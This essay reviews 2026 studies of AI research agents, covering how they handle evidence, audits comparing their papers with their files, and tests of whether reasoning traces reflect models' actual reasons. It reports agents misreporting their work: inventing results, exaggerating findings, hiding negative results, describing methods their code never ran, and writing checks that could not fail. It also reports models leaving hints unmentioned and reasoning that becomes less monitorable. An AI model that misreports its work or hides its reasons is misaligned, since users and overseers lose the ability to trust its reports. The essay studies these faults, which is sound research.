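Ríos-García and colleagues contrast agents with human practitioners, who adapt their reasoning to the task, but they did not label any human's work in the same way, so how people would score is unknown. A chemist's notes on a routine identification might well include some results without comment. Bisht and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agents do not reliably consider what the data would look like if their hypothesis were wrong. They add that people do not do this spontaneously either, and that scientists acquire the habit through years of practice among other scientists.

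### Base model or scaffold?

If agents handle evidence badly, developers want to know whether to change the model or the software around it. Ríos-García and colleagues approached this by measuring what predicts success. They first gave each base model multiple-choice questions on every domain, some about facts and some about reasoning. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, converts the answers into an ability score θ by assuming that

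P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply it separates able from less able test-takers. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the log-odds of solving an agent task from these ability scores, the domain and scope of the task, the individual task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4 per cent of the variance that this model explains, domain and scope for 30.1 per cent, the scaffold for 1.5 per cent and the tool descriptions for 0.1 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on scaffolds cannot fix the faults and that developers will have to train base models to reason better.

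The shares of variance attributed to the model and the scaffold depend on which models and scaffolds are compared. This study compared three models of very unequal ability with two scaffolds that differ mainly in how the model expresses an action. A study of three similar models in two very different scaffolds could easily have produced the opposite result. Corral also supports scaffolds for planning and reflection, but this comparison did not include them, and Ríos-García and colleagues say that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve.

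The scaffold also had some large effects that the 1.5 per cent doesn't reflect. GPT-OSS-120B built no catalyst surfaces in ReAct and all of them with tool calling. Its score on the easiest synthesis tasks was 5 per cent in ReAct and 78 per cent with tool calling. Formatting is one likely reason, since 41 per cent of its traces contained malformed responses, such as missing tags in ReAct. Claude did better in ReAct on some tasks, scoring 46 per cent on the middle level of ion identification, compared with 22 per cent with tool calling. Ríos-García and colleagues tried eight versions of their statistical model, but none lets the effect of the scaffold vary between base models, so an advantage for one model and a disadvantage for another partly cancel out.

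This also affects the labelled traces, which all came from ReAct. Many of GPT-OSS-120B's traces must show it struggling with the format, and these reveal little about how it treats evidence when the software works.

Finally, the analysis measures task success, not how a scaffold affects belief revision. Neither scaffold kept a record of the agent's beliefs, so finding out whether such a record would help requires trials that include one. A more elaborate scaffold is not enough by itself to produce belief revision. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) applies a similar labelling to an agent that plans its work, and finds that the agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it.

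### Continuing someone else's run

In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues copied part of a recorded run into the history of a new agent working on the same task. They copied either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The software repeated the recorded tool calls to put the environment in the matching state, and the agent continued as though the earlier steps were its own. Some of the recorded runs had succeeded and others had failed.

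When agents had to train a program to predict material properties, seeing one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate. For spectra and ions, early steps made little difference, and the agents improved only when they got nearly all of a successful run. When they got nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12 per cent or less in these two domains but stayed at 40 per cent or more in property prediction.

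The failed runs are the stronger evidence. Only the history changed, while the base model and task stayed the same, so the history must have caused the drop. An agent that inherited a mistaken line of reasoning about a spectrum rarely corrected it. The ion results are harder to interpret because the sample, unlike a spectrum, can be used up. A replayed failure may have left too little of it for the tests that would have exposed the mistake.

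Ríos-García and colleagues also say that the reasoning faults persist when agents receive nearly complete successful runs, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It measured how often agents succeeded, not how they reasoned after the steps they were given. The success rate did go up in those conditions, though an agent one step from the end of a correct solution has little left to reason about. The early steps of a chemistry problem didn't help, which is unsurprising if they consist of looking up the available reagents, because that gives no clue about the answer.

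### Succeeding every time

In the same experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues ran each task 15 times per condition, at a setting that lets the model's output vary between attempts. They used these runs to estimate reliability, measured as the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed. Without any head start, this chance fell below 5 per cent by the time *k* reached four to six in the spectra and ion domains.

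A fall like this follows from multiplying probabilities. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, and even one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has only about a 33 per cent chance.

How steeply the curve falls for a whole set of tasks depends on how the failures are distributed among them. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50 per cent, and its chance of solving a task *k* times in a row is also 50 per cent for any *k*. The steep fall therefore shows that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed the same task. The design partly guaranteed this, because Ríos-García and colleagues needed both successful and failed runs to copy from and so used only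 tasks with success rates between 20 and 80 per cent.

This kind of unreliability does more harm when answers can't be checked. If each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.5 of succeeding, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97 per cent of the time, which is excellent if a proof checker or an assay can pick out the right one. A user who sees only one answer and has no such check is much worse off, because the answer depends on which of the possible runs happened to occur.

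### Changing the data for newer models

This study tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, both now well behind the frontier. Several studies from the second half of 2026 examine how newer models treat evidence, but they use different methods, so none gives an updated figure comparable to the 68 or 26 per cent.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested how changing the evidence affected agents' answers. They made two edited versions of the data files for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. One version lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and in the other the evidence pointed to a different option. They confirmed every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

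With the original data, agents built on Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly. Without data, they still got 83 per cent right. When the evidence supported a different answer, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. When the evidence was missing, they stated in 35 per cent of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, but usually gave the original answer anyway. One agent, looking for the gene that marks the cells lining blood vessels, noticed that PECAM1 was not in the data set but still answered PECAM1. Zhang and Li count an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By this standard, the Claude agents scored 41 per cent.

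Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, because PECAM1 is a textbook marker for these cells and one strange data set should not overturn that. If an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the textbook answer and the data are 20 times as probable under another answer, the odds fall only to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. But an agent that reasoned this way should report the conflict and a lower confidence, and in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents also had to choose an answer because the questions were multiple choice. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the agents chose the original answer less than half as often after losing the evidence.

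Prior knowledge seems to be much of the cause. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, and did about as well as before on the original data. So the agents could analyse the data, but often relied on what they already knew when they could see the names. This fault might matter less in a field where nobody knows the answer yet.

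Zhang and Li also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a trace. For any run, one can construct two agents that behave identically on the original data, with the same written reasoning and the same answer, but respond differently when the data change. Someone who has only that run cannot tell which agent produced it. The limit also applies to epistemic graphs, however accurate their labels.

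Newer models sometimes handle evidence very well. In the three highest-scoring outcomes that *DISCERN* (2026) lists from its tests, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 got full marks for fidelity to the evidence and 2.4 to 3 points out of 3 for scientific reasoning. Because these are the best outcomes, they don't show how often models do this well.

### Why evidence goes unused

The label "evidence non-uptake" covers an agent that overlooks a result, one that sees its importance but disregards it, and one that cannot work out what it means. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial organisms whose workings the researchers know completely to tell these cases apart. Each organism has 20 genes with invented names, three external signals, three observable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent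 gets 31 experiments, in which it can block, raise or lower genes and switch on signals. It must name the fault before it proposes a repair.

The agents were better at repairing than at diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored 55 per cent on diagnosis. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for the fault. Gogleva and colleagues could calculate what every possible experiment would have shown under every possible fault. In some organisms, a rival explanation fitted the first observations but experiments could rule it out. Agents ran at least one experiment that favoured the true fault over a rival in 91 per cent of sessions with these organisms, but made the right diagnosis in only 30 per cent of those sessions. One agent tested its favoured gene, G008, in three ways, and each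 result counted against it. The agent ran 14 more experiments, blamed G008 anyway, and then repaired the organism.

This looks like the behaviour Ríos-García and colleagues describe, and the scoring used no AI judge. To find out what the agents could not do, Gogleva and colleagues showed the seven models single results along with two possible faults and the measurement each fault predicted. The models nearly always picked the fault that the result supported, and when they had started with the wrong one, they gave it up at least 94 per cent of the time. When they had the full log of a session and the predictions, they were right 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Without the predictions, their accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent.

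So these models would revise their conclusions and could find the decisive result in a long record, but they had trouble working out what each hypothesis predicted. An agent that cannot do this cannot estimate a likelihood ratio. Its trace would show that it obtained a result and never used it, which would look the same as carelessness or stubbornness.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The models had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which left little room to work out predictions for about 20 experiments. The puzzle is also hard, because the agents don't know how the genes are connected. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene in turn scored only 10 per cent on diagnosis. The most recent models in the study, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, are also older than four of the five that Zhang and Li tested. Zhang and Li's agents handled the analysis well when they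 could not recognize the genes, so agents may ignore evidence for different reasons in different tasks.

Gogleva and colleagues also found the opposite error. They included 43 results that did not help to choose between the two faults, because both predicted almost the same measurement. The models recognized this in only 30 to 53 per cent of cases and otherwise usually chose whichever prediction was slightly closer. When asked whether to keep or revise a working hypothesis after such a result, they revised it in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model. Each of those changes would probably appear as a productive revision in an epistemic graph.

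## Audits of agents' papers against their own files

Most people who use a research agent's work will read only its paper. An audit checks whether they can rely on the paper by comparing it with the agent's code, logs and data. For example, if a paper reports an average over ten training runs but the logs contain only nine, the paper is wrong about what the agent did, even if its conclusion is true.

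This comparison needs no answer key, so it works on open questions. It also catches errors that a reader couldn't find from the paper alone. Ding and colleagues point out that a grader who reads only the write-up will accept an invented number, and that checking whether code exists doesn't help, because the code may look plausible. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to have checked its analysis of two historical texts against a catalogue of 44 passages, although its code contains no such catalogue. An AI grader that never compared the paper with the code gave the work full marks.

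An audit can show that a paper misdescribes what an agent did, but it reveals much less about why the agent changed its mind, because the agent could have produced the same files for different reasons.

### Eight hundred runs

Fei and colleagues released their audit, AutoResearchEval, in August 2026. They turned 100 published papers from seven fields into research tasks. In 70 of these, the agent was given the background and an unresolved question, chose its own method, and got no feedback on its progress. The other 30 had a score to beat. Eight agents, each with a different base model, attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit.

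Experts first read complete runs along with their files, wrote down whatever had gone wrong, and sorted the faults into 45 patterns. An AI judge then labelled all 800 runs. On average, it found 16 of the 45 patterns in each run. These are some of the most common, with invented results added for comparison:

| Pattern | Share of runs | Range across the eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-review names a severe flaw, which the agent leaves uncorrected | 82.5% | 60–92% |
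| The paper exaggerates its findings and hides negative results | 78.1% | 69–88% |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments | 77.5% | 72–81% |
| The code differs from the described method | 72.1% | 54–87% |
| The test is circular, for example because the agent built the answer into synthetic data | 69.0% | 64–74% |
| Claims in the paper can't be traced to code or logs | 60.5% | 46–77% |
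| The agent invented results | 15.6% | 3–36% |

One mismatch between method and code is in a gravitational-wave paper by an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent wrote that it used second-order calculations of how orbiting objects lose energy, and cited a real publication that contains them. It concluded that LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, would need such calculations. But the code never loaded them and instead used a polynomial whose coefficients the agent had typed in, so the size of the supposed second-order effect depended on the numbers the agent chose.

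Fei and colleagues describe this pattern as papers reporting procedures that the code never carried out, but their formal definition compares the code with the method in the agent's "proposal". The 72.1 per cent may therefore include some agents that changed their plans for good reasons and said so.

Fei and colleagues blame the base models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. But their design can't separate the effects of model and scaffold, since each model ran in only one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, one in OpenAI's Codex and one in Google's Gemini CLI.

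### A forecast and its broken baseline

In one task, the agent had to test whether a small, interpretable model could beat a deep neural network at forecasting the energy a building needs for heating and cooling. It downloaded real energy data, split them by date so that the test period came after the training period, and scaled the inputs using only the training period. It then trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and two generalized additive models (GAMs), which are easy to interpret because they add up a separate curve for each input. The smaller GAM's error was 22.4 per cent lower than the LSTM's.

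The trouble was the LSTM. A standard measure of a forecast is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the mean. The LSTM scored 0.076, and the agent itself noted that scores above 0.6 are typical. The network had learned almost nothing, so beating it was no achievement. If the 22.4 per cent refers to root-mean-square error, the GAM's squared error was about 0.776² ≈ 0.60 times the network's, which gives it an R² of about 1 − 0.60 × 0.924 ≈ 0.44. The winner would then have been mediocre too.

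In a review at the end of its paper, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple forecast that repeats the last observed value, which it had called for in the review. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 per cent figure.

Every number in this paper is correct, and a patient reader will find its flaw. But the abstract presents as a finding a claim that the agent had already rejected in the review, and someone who read only the abstract would not know that. It is hard to tell which of the two reflects what the agent believed.

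### How to read the 82.5 per cent

The instructions partly explain why agents left flaws in place. In the last stage, the agent had to reread its paper as a sceptical reviewer, add a review naming the single weakest point, and say what evidence would change the verdict. It did not have to revise the paper afterwards, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would name a flaw without fixing it. The agents did have some reason to tone down their claims, because the template for a separate results file called for an honestly hedged conclusion where the evidence was weak. An added instruction to fix the weakest point before finishing might have lowered the figure a lot, but Fei and colleagues did not try this.

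The judge's setup also pushed it to find fault. It normally had to list 25 to 40 separate issues per run, including at least three about the agent's self-review. If the list was too short, a program rejected it and the judge had to add at least five more issues. One rule was to count it as a problem when the agent named a flaw without correcting it.

Deciding whether a flaw was severe and whether the agent left it uncorrected also takes judgement. Fei and colleagues place this pattern in a group called "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability" and have less confidence in all the rates in that group, because people find it harder to agree about an agent's reasoning than about whether two files contradict each other. The 72.1 per cent rate for mismatches between method and code belongs to a group they consider more reliable.

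The 82.5 per cent figure is good evidence that agents often recognize a weakness and submit the paper anyway, at least when nobody asks them to do more, but much weaker evidence that they can't act on their own criticism. In the expert-graded projects, agents that went through repeated reviews narrowed their claims, though they never started over with a different approach.

### A judge that can open the files

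The judge, Claude Opus 5, also ran as an agent. It could search the logs, open the final code, rerun short calculations and consult the withheld answers. It had to support each issue with a line number, a file name or an exact value.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs for comparison. The judge agreed with them on 92.1 per cent of decisions about whether a pattern was present. The same model agreed on 84.6 per cent when it read only the transcript, in a single call. Both figures look high because most patterns are absent from most runs, so even uninformed judges would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

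κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply a *p*ₑ of about 0.68 for the judge with file access, so its kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The judge that saw only the transcript had a kappa of 0.53.

Access to the files probably explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. The better judge also had a detailed rubric and could work in many steps, while the other had to answer at once. Giving both judges the same rubric and the same amount of time would isolate the effect of the files.

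Despite the quota, the judge found slightly fewer faults than the experts did. About 15 per cent of its labels were not among the experts' labels, and it missed about 19 per cent of theirs, so for every 100 labels from the judge, the experts would have given about 85.4 / 0.807 ≈ 106. But both used the same rubric, so both would have found too many faults if the rubric set the bar for a failure too low. Fei and colleagues had also refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, over five rounds, which makes agreement there easier than on new runs. They report agreement only for all the patterns together, so the accuracy of the 82.5 per cent figure is unknown.

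### One hundred and thirty-five follow-up papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, told their agents in advance what the audit would check. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also helped specify the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and these conditions, which included a rule that every number must trace to a log. The agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if they stopped before they considered the work complete.

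The conditions came in three sets: integrity (whether the paper truthfully describes the work), completeness (whether all the required files are there), and sufficiency (whether the science meets the standard the scientist set). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times, and a condition counted as met if the model found it met at least three times.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only one paper had all its files. The missing files included plans written before the evaluation and records of attempted work, which readers need to detect an unreported search.

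None of the 135 papers met the scientists' standard, but this result is harder to interpret. 83 papers missed a scientific target, and some of the targets may be out of reach for anyone because nobody had carried out these studies before. But 120 papers fell short on method or protocol, which the agents could control.

The integrity check is strict, because a paper that misses one criterion fails. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reanalysed the published judgements, which cover 2,376 criteria, or about 18 per paper. Some failures are small. One paper claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320. The judge hardly ever recorded overt cheating, such as typing in a result and presenting it as computed. Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which is too harsh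 for errors like a miscounted seed.

Nobody has run the same check on human-written papers and their files. Statcheck, a program that recomputes the p-values in psychology papers, provides a rough comparison. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined.

Some errors in the agents' papers came from checks that could not have failed. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the experiments had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read 64 runs by hand and found some form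 of lenient checking in 58.

In 34 of the 64, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its new method missed a target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on three other materials, and then focused the paper on these results. Someone who wanted the method to work would see this as a failure to persist, but readers should want a paper to disclose such shortfalls.

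### Misplaced or invented numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in the agents' papers are real but misattributed, rather than invented. They compared 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand with the agents' files. After they excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched the result they were supposed to describe, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 did not appear at all. One paper, for example, credited its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992, which was the baseline's score in the files.

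This conclusion is less secure than 47 out of 53 makes it seem, because the files contain so many values that almost any number will turn up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made reported numbers wrong by changing their last digits, about 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched an entry in the files. A match is therefore at most about 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1 times as probable for a misplaced number as for an invented one. The fidelity score is better evidence, because it matches a value of the same quantity for a different method. Another of their examples, a multiplier of 1.57, matches a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

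They also wrote a program, with no language model in it, that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It looks for entries with the right value and compares the words around the number in the paper (*C*) with the words in the entry's label and file path (*E*):

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The score rises with the number of words they share and falls when a label is so long that it would match almost anything. The program certifies a number if the score is at least 0.12 and none of ten slightly altered versions of the number scores as high. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, so the program certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score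 of 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

People confirmed 78 of the 85 results that the program certified. In papers set aside for testing, however, 19 of the 31 results it declined to certify were correctly sourced. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the human labellers, recognized 95 per cent of the correctly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. An AI judge that reads the right files can still approve a misplaced number because the number resembles something in them.

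### How much the models differ

The results of *Into the Unknown* vary so much between models that an average over all nine would be misleading.

| Base model | Integrity criteria met | Papers passing the integrity check, of 15 | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% |
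| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% |

The number of papers that pass exaggerates the differences between agents, because a paper has to meet every criterion. If the 18 criteria were independent, an agent that met each with a probability of 0.978 would pass about 67 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁸ ≈ 0.67). At 0.904 the figure is about 16 per cent, and at 0.65 it is less than 0.1 per cent. Six agents meet between half and two-thirds of the criteria, so one would expect them to have no passes, as they do. But the gap is large even without this effect. If a paper needed to meet only 90 per cent of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 of its 15 papers, and those six agents would still pass on none.

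The differences between models count against the idea that misreporting is built into research agents. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers and in none of GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 5 met fewer integrity criteria than Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 met far more than either. Fei and colleagues had argued that stronger models would probably not eliminate unsupported claims, because agents are already able to catch them and only need to be required to compare the paper with the files. Every agent in *Into the Unknown* had such a requirement, and most failed anyway, though the newest models did much better.

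GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring model, so it may have favoured papers by OpenAI's models. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers. It also found the papers by OpenAI's models the cleanest by a wide margin, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for their lead. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked the three groups of models (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order, but the total of 114 failures depends a good deal on the judge.

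Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with the scientists, who each read three follow-ups to their own paper. The judge's findings matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and 83 per cent of the weaknesses they raised as reviewers that the rubric covered. The judge can therefore detect faults that experts notice, but the comparison doesn't measure how often it flags things experts would accept. The scientists also read the papers without auditing the files, so their comments can't confirm the judge's integrity verdicts.

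The program that certifies numbers doesn't use a model, and its results give some support to the ranking. In the 99 papers it could process, it certified on average 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8 to 17 per cent of every other agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the numbers trace to results rather than how easily the program can read the files, but their figures suggest that both matter. If the program certified 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 92 per cent of those certifications were right, it must have certified at least 70 per cent of the correctly sourced numbers, compared with about a third across the hand-labelled papers. GPT-6 Astra probably labels its files more clearly, which makes its work easier to check but doesn't make its numbers more accurate.

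The official judge scored Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but the program certified only 14 per cent of its numbers. One possible reason is that the judge applies only two or three criteria per paper to tracing numbers, so it mainly checks the headline results. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and the rest less accurately. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of its numbers to test it.

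GPT-6 Astra was also the fastest agent, with a median run of 1.3 hours, compared with 19.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It met the most criteria for completeness and scientific content, so it did not succeed just by attempting little and having less to misreport. Longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but this association disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for agent and task.

### When developers check their own system

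Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, give a much more favourable account of a system they built at Google. They gave it problems from 107 papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and report that it improved on the published method in 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2 per cent. They describe the code that comes with its papers as "fully verified".

ScientistTwo is designed to act on criticism. At most stages, a critic agent can accept a result, reject it or send it back for more work. The system tests an idea on part of a benchmark before running all of it, then removes components one at a time to see which cause the improvement. When a simulated reviewer objects to a draft, another agent writes and runs new experiments, and a further agent can send the project back for changes to the idea. If a reviewer in this system had called a baseline broken, the objection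 could have led to a new experiment instead of a paragraph at the end of the paper. This depends on the critics, which are also language models, noticing such faults.

Revising a paper until a reviewer approves also makes that reviewer's approval less informative. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that one of the two AI reviewers used to evaluate ScientistTwo's papers was part of the system. That reviewer accepted 92 per cent of the papers, while the one the developers had kept out of the system accepted 72 per cent. The two reviewers may have different standards, but the gap would also be expected if the system had learned to satisfy its own reviewer. Nine people rated 33 of the papers about as highly as accepted papers by human authors. Their ratings are better evidence of quality, though reviewers do not ordinarily compare a paper with its logs.

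Developers can also audit the files by rerunning the code to confirm that it produces the published scores and looking up each reference to confirm that it exists. These checks would catch many invented numbers and citations. But agents in AutoResearchEval invented results in only 15.6 per cent of runs, while in 72.1 per cent of runs, their code differed from the method the paper described. Rerunning the code does not reveal this mismatch, because the code can still produce the published scores. Similarly, confirming that a reference exists does not show that it supports the sentence citing it.

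Reproducible scores can also be too high. ScientistTwo generates and tests ideas until it has enough successes or runs out of rounds, then picks the best one. Suppose ten ideas are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the idea's true level. If the final paper reports that score, rerunning the code will reproduce the same inflated result. Correcting it requires testing the chosen idea on new data.

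An audit by developers can still be careful and correct, since they have all the files and good reason to find mistakes before outsiders do. But they decide what to check and can keep adjusting the system until it passes, so others need the files to test what the audit left out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public release of ScientistTwo. Lee and colleagues published the papers, the agents' working files and every judgement from *Into the Unknown*, which allowed another team to discover that a different judge passes twice as many papers.

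## Experiments on whether models report their reasons truthfully

Audits seldom reveal why an agent changed its mind. To find out, researchers change something the model reads and check whether its explanation changes to match. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with prompts that nudged language models towards a particular answer, for example by making (A) the right option in every worked example. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when the nudges influenced an answer, the models explained it without acknowledging them.

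*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, compares such results with experiments on people that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. The participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes, so a false explanation is not necessarily a lie.

### Planting a cue

Developers later trained "reasoning models" to reason at length in writing before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether these models were more open about what influenced them. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

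Tests like this compare two runs. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), one run adds a sentence in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. The paper keeps only the cases where adding this sentence changed the model's answer from wrong to right and the model's reasoning never mentions the suggestion.

Some answers would have changed even without the hint, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 of 100 questions when it sees the hint, and on 10 when researchers ask again without it. The hint accounts for about 40 of the 50 changes. If 10 of the 50 explanations mention the hint, the model has acknowledged it in about 25 per cent of the cases where it changed the answer (10 of 40), rather than 20 per cent (10 of 50).

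Not mentioning a hint is also less serious than inventing a reason. The model may have considered an option because of the hint and then found a good argument for it. Similarly, a chemist who tests a colleague's guess and confirms it might not mention the colleague in the write-up.

Looking at a model before it writes an argument can help show whether the argument mattered. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Using activations from before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted its use of the hint as accurately as an AI monitor that read the whole trace. So the model often seems to lean towards the hint before it has given any argument, though a good argument can still reverse that lean.

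### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced this kind of test by making a model answer early or removing steps from its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors and checks whether the model carries them forward. As its title suggests, how much the written reasoning matters depends on the task's difficulty.

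This makes sense because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. It can answer an easy question directly and add an explanation that played no part in the answer, but for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, among others, as observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This is a good reason to take traces seriously. If an agent works out a diffusion rate over forty lines, the numbers in those lines are probably the ones it used.

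A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out part of the cause. For example, an agent may need its written arithmetic to decide between two hypotheses, but it may have picked those two because of a remark in the prompt that it never mentions.

Newer models also need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone who reads it is less likely to catch a problem. Yet in the audit of 135 follow-up papers, GPT-6 Astra described its own work more accurately than any other model. Evidently, an agent can get better at reporting what it did even as its written reasoning reveals less about why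 it did it.

### The belief-action gap

These tests mostly use single questions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed an agent's decisions while it was making them. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 map. At each step it saw the whole map, wrote out its reasoning and moved one cell. The researchers collected 3,194 such decisions.

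For 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut off the reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. If six changes were spread evenly, the last would come at about 86 per cent, so the changes must cluster early. In 753 decisions, the text also contained an explicit commitment to an action. The forced choice had settled before that commitment in all but one of these, by a median of 523 tokens.

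A reader of the trace would therefore think most decisions were made later than they were. Okcu and colleagues define settling as the point after which the preferred action stays the same, so the text after that point never changed the decision, though it may still have served as a check.

For 46 decisions, they also asked the model at each cut-off point about its current situation, such as whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of six answers about the situation switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model moved from a good action to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

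This result shows that the reported beliefs rarely explain a change of action, but it doesn't show that the model gave false reasons. The map was in view throughout, so the model received no new evidence while it reasoned. It probably changed its preferred action mostly because it was working out the route, which questions about the key and the door don't cover. The reports did contain some information, because they improved predictions of whether a good choice would soon turn into a bad one.

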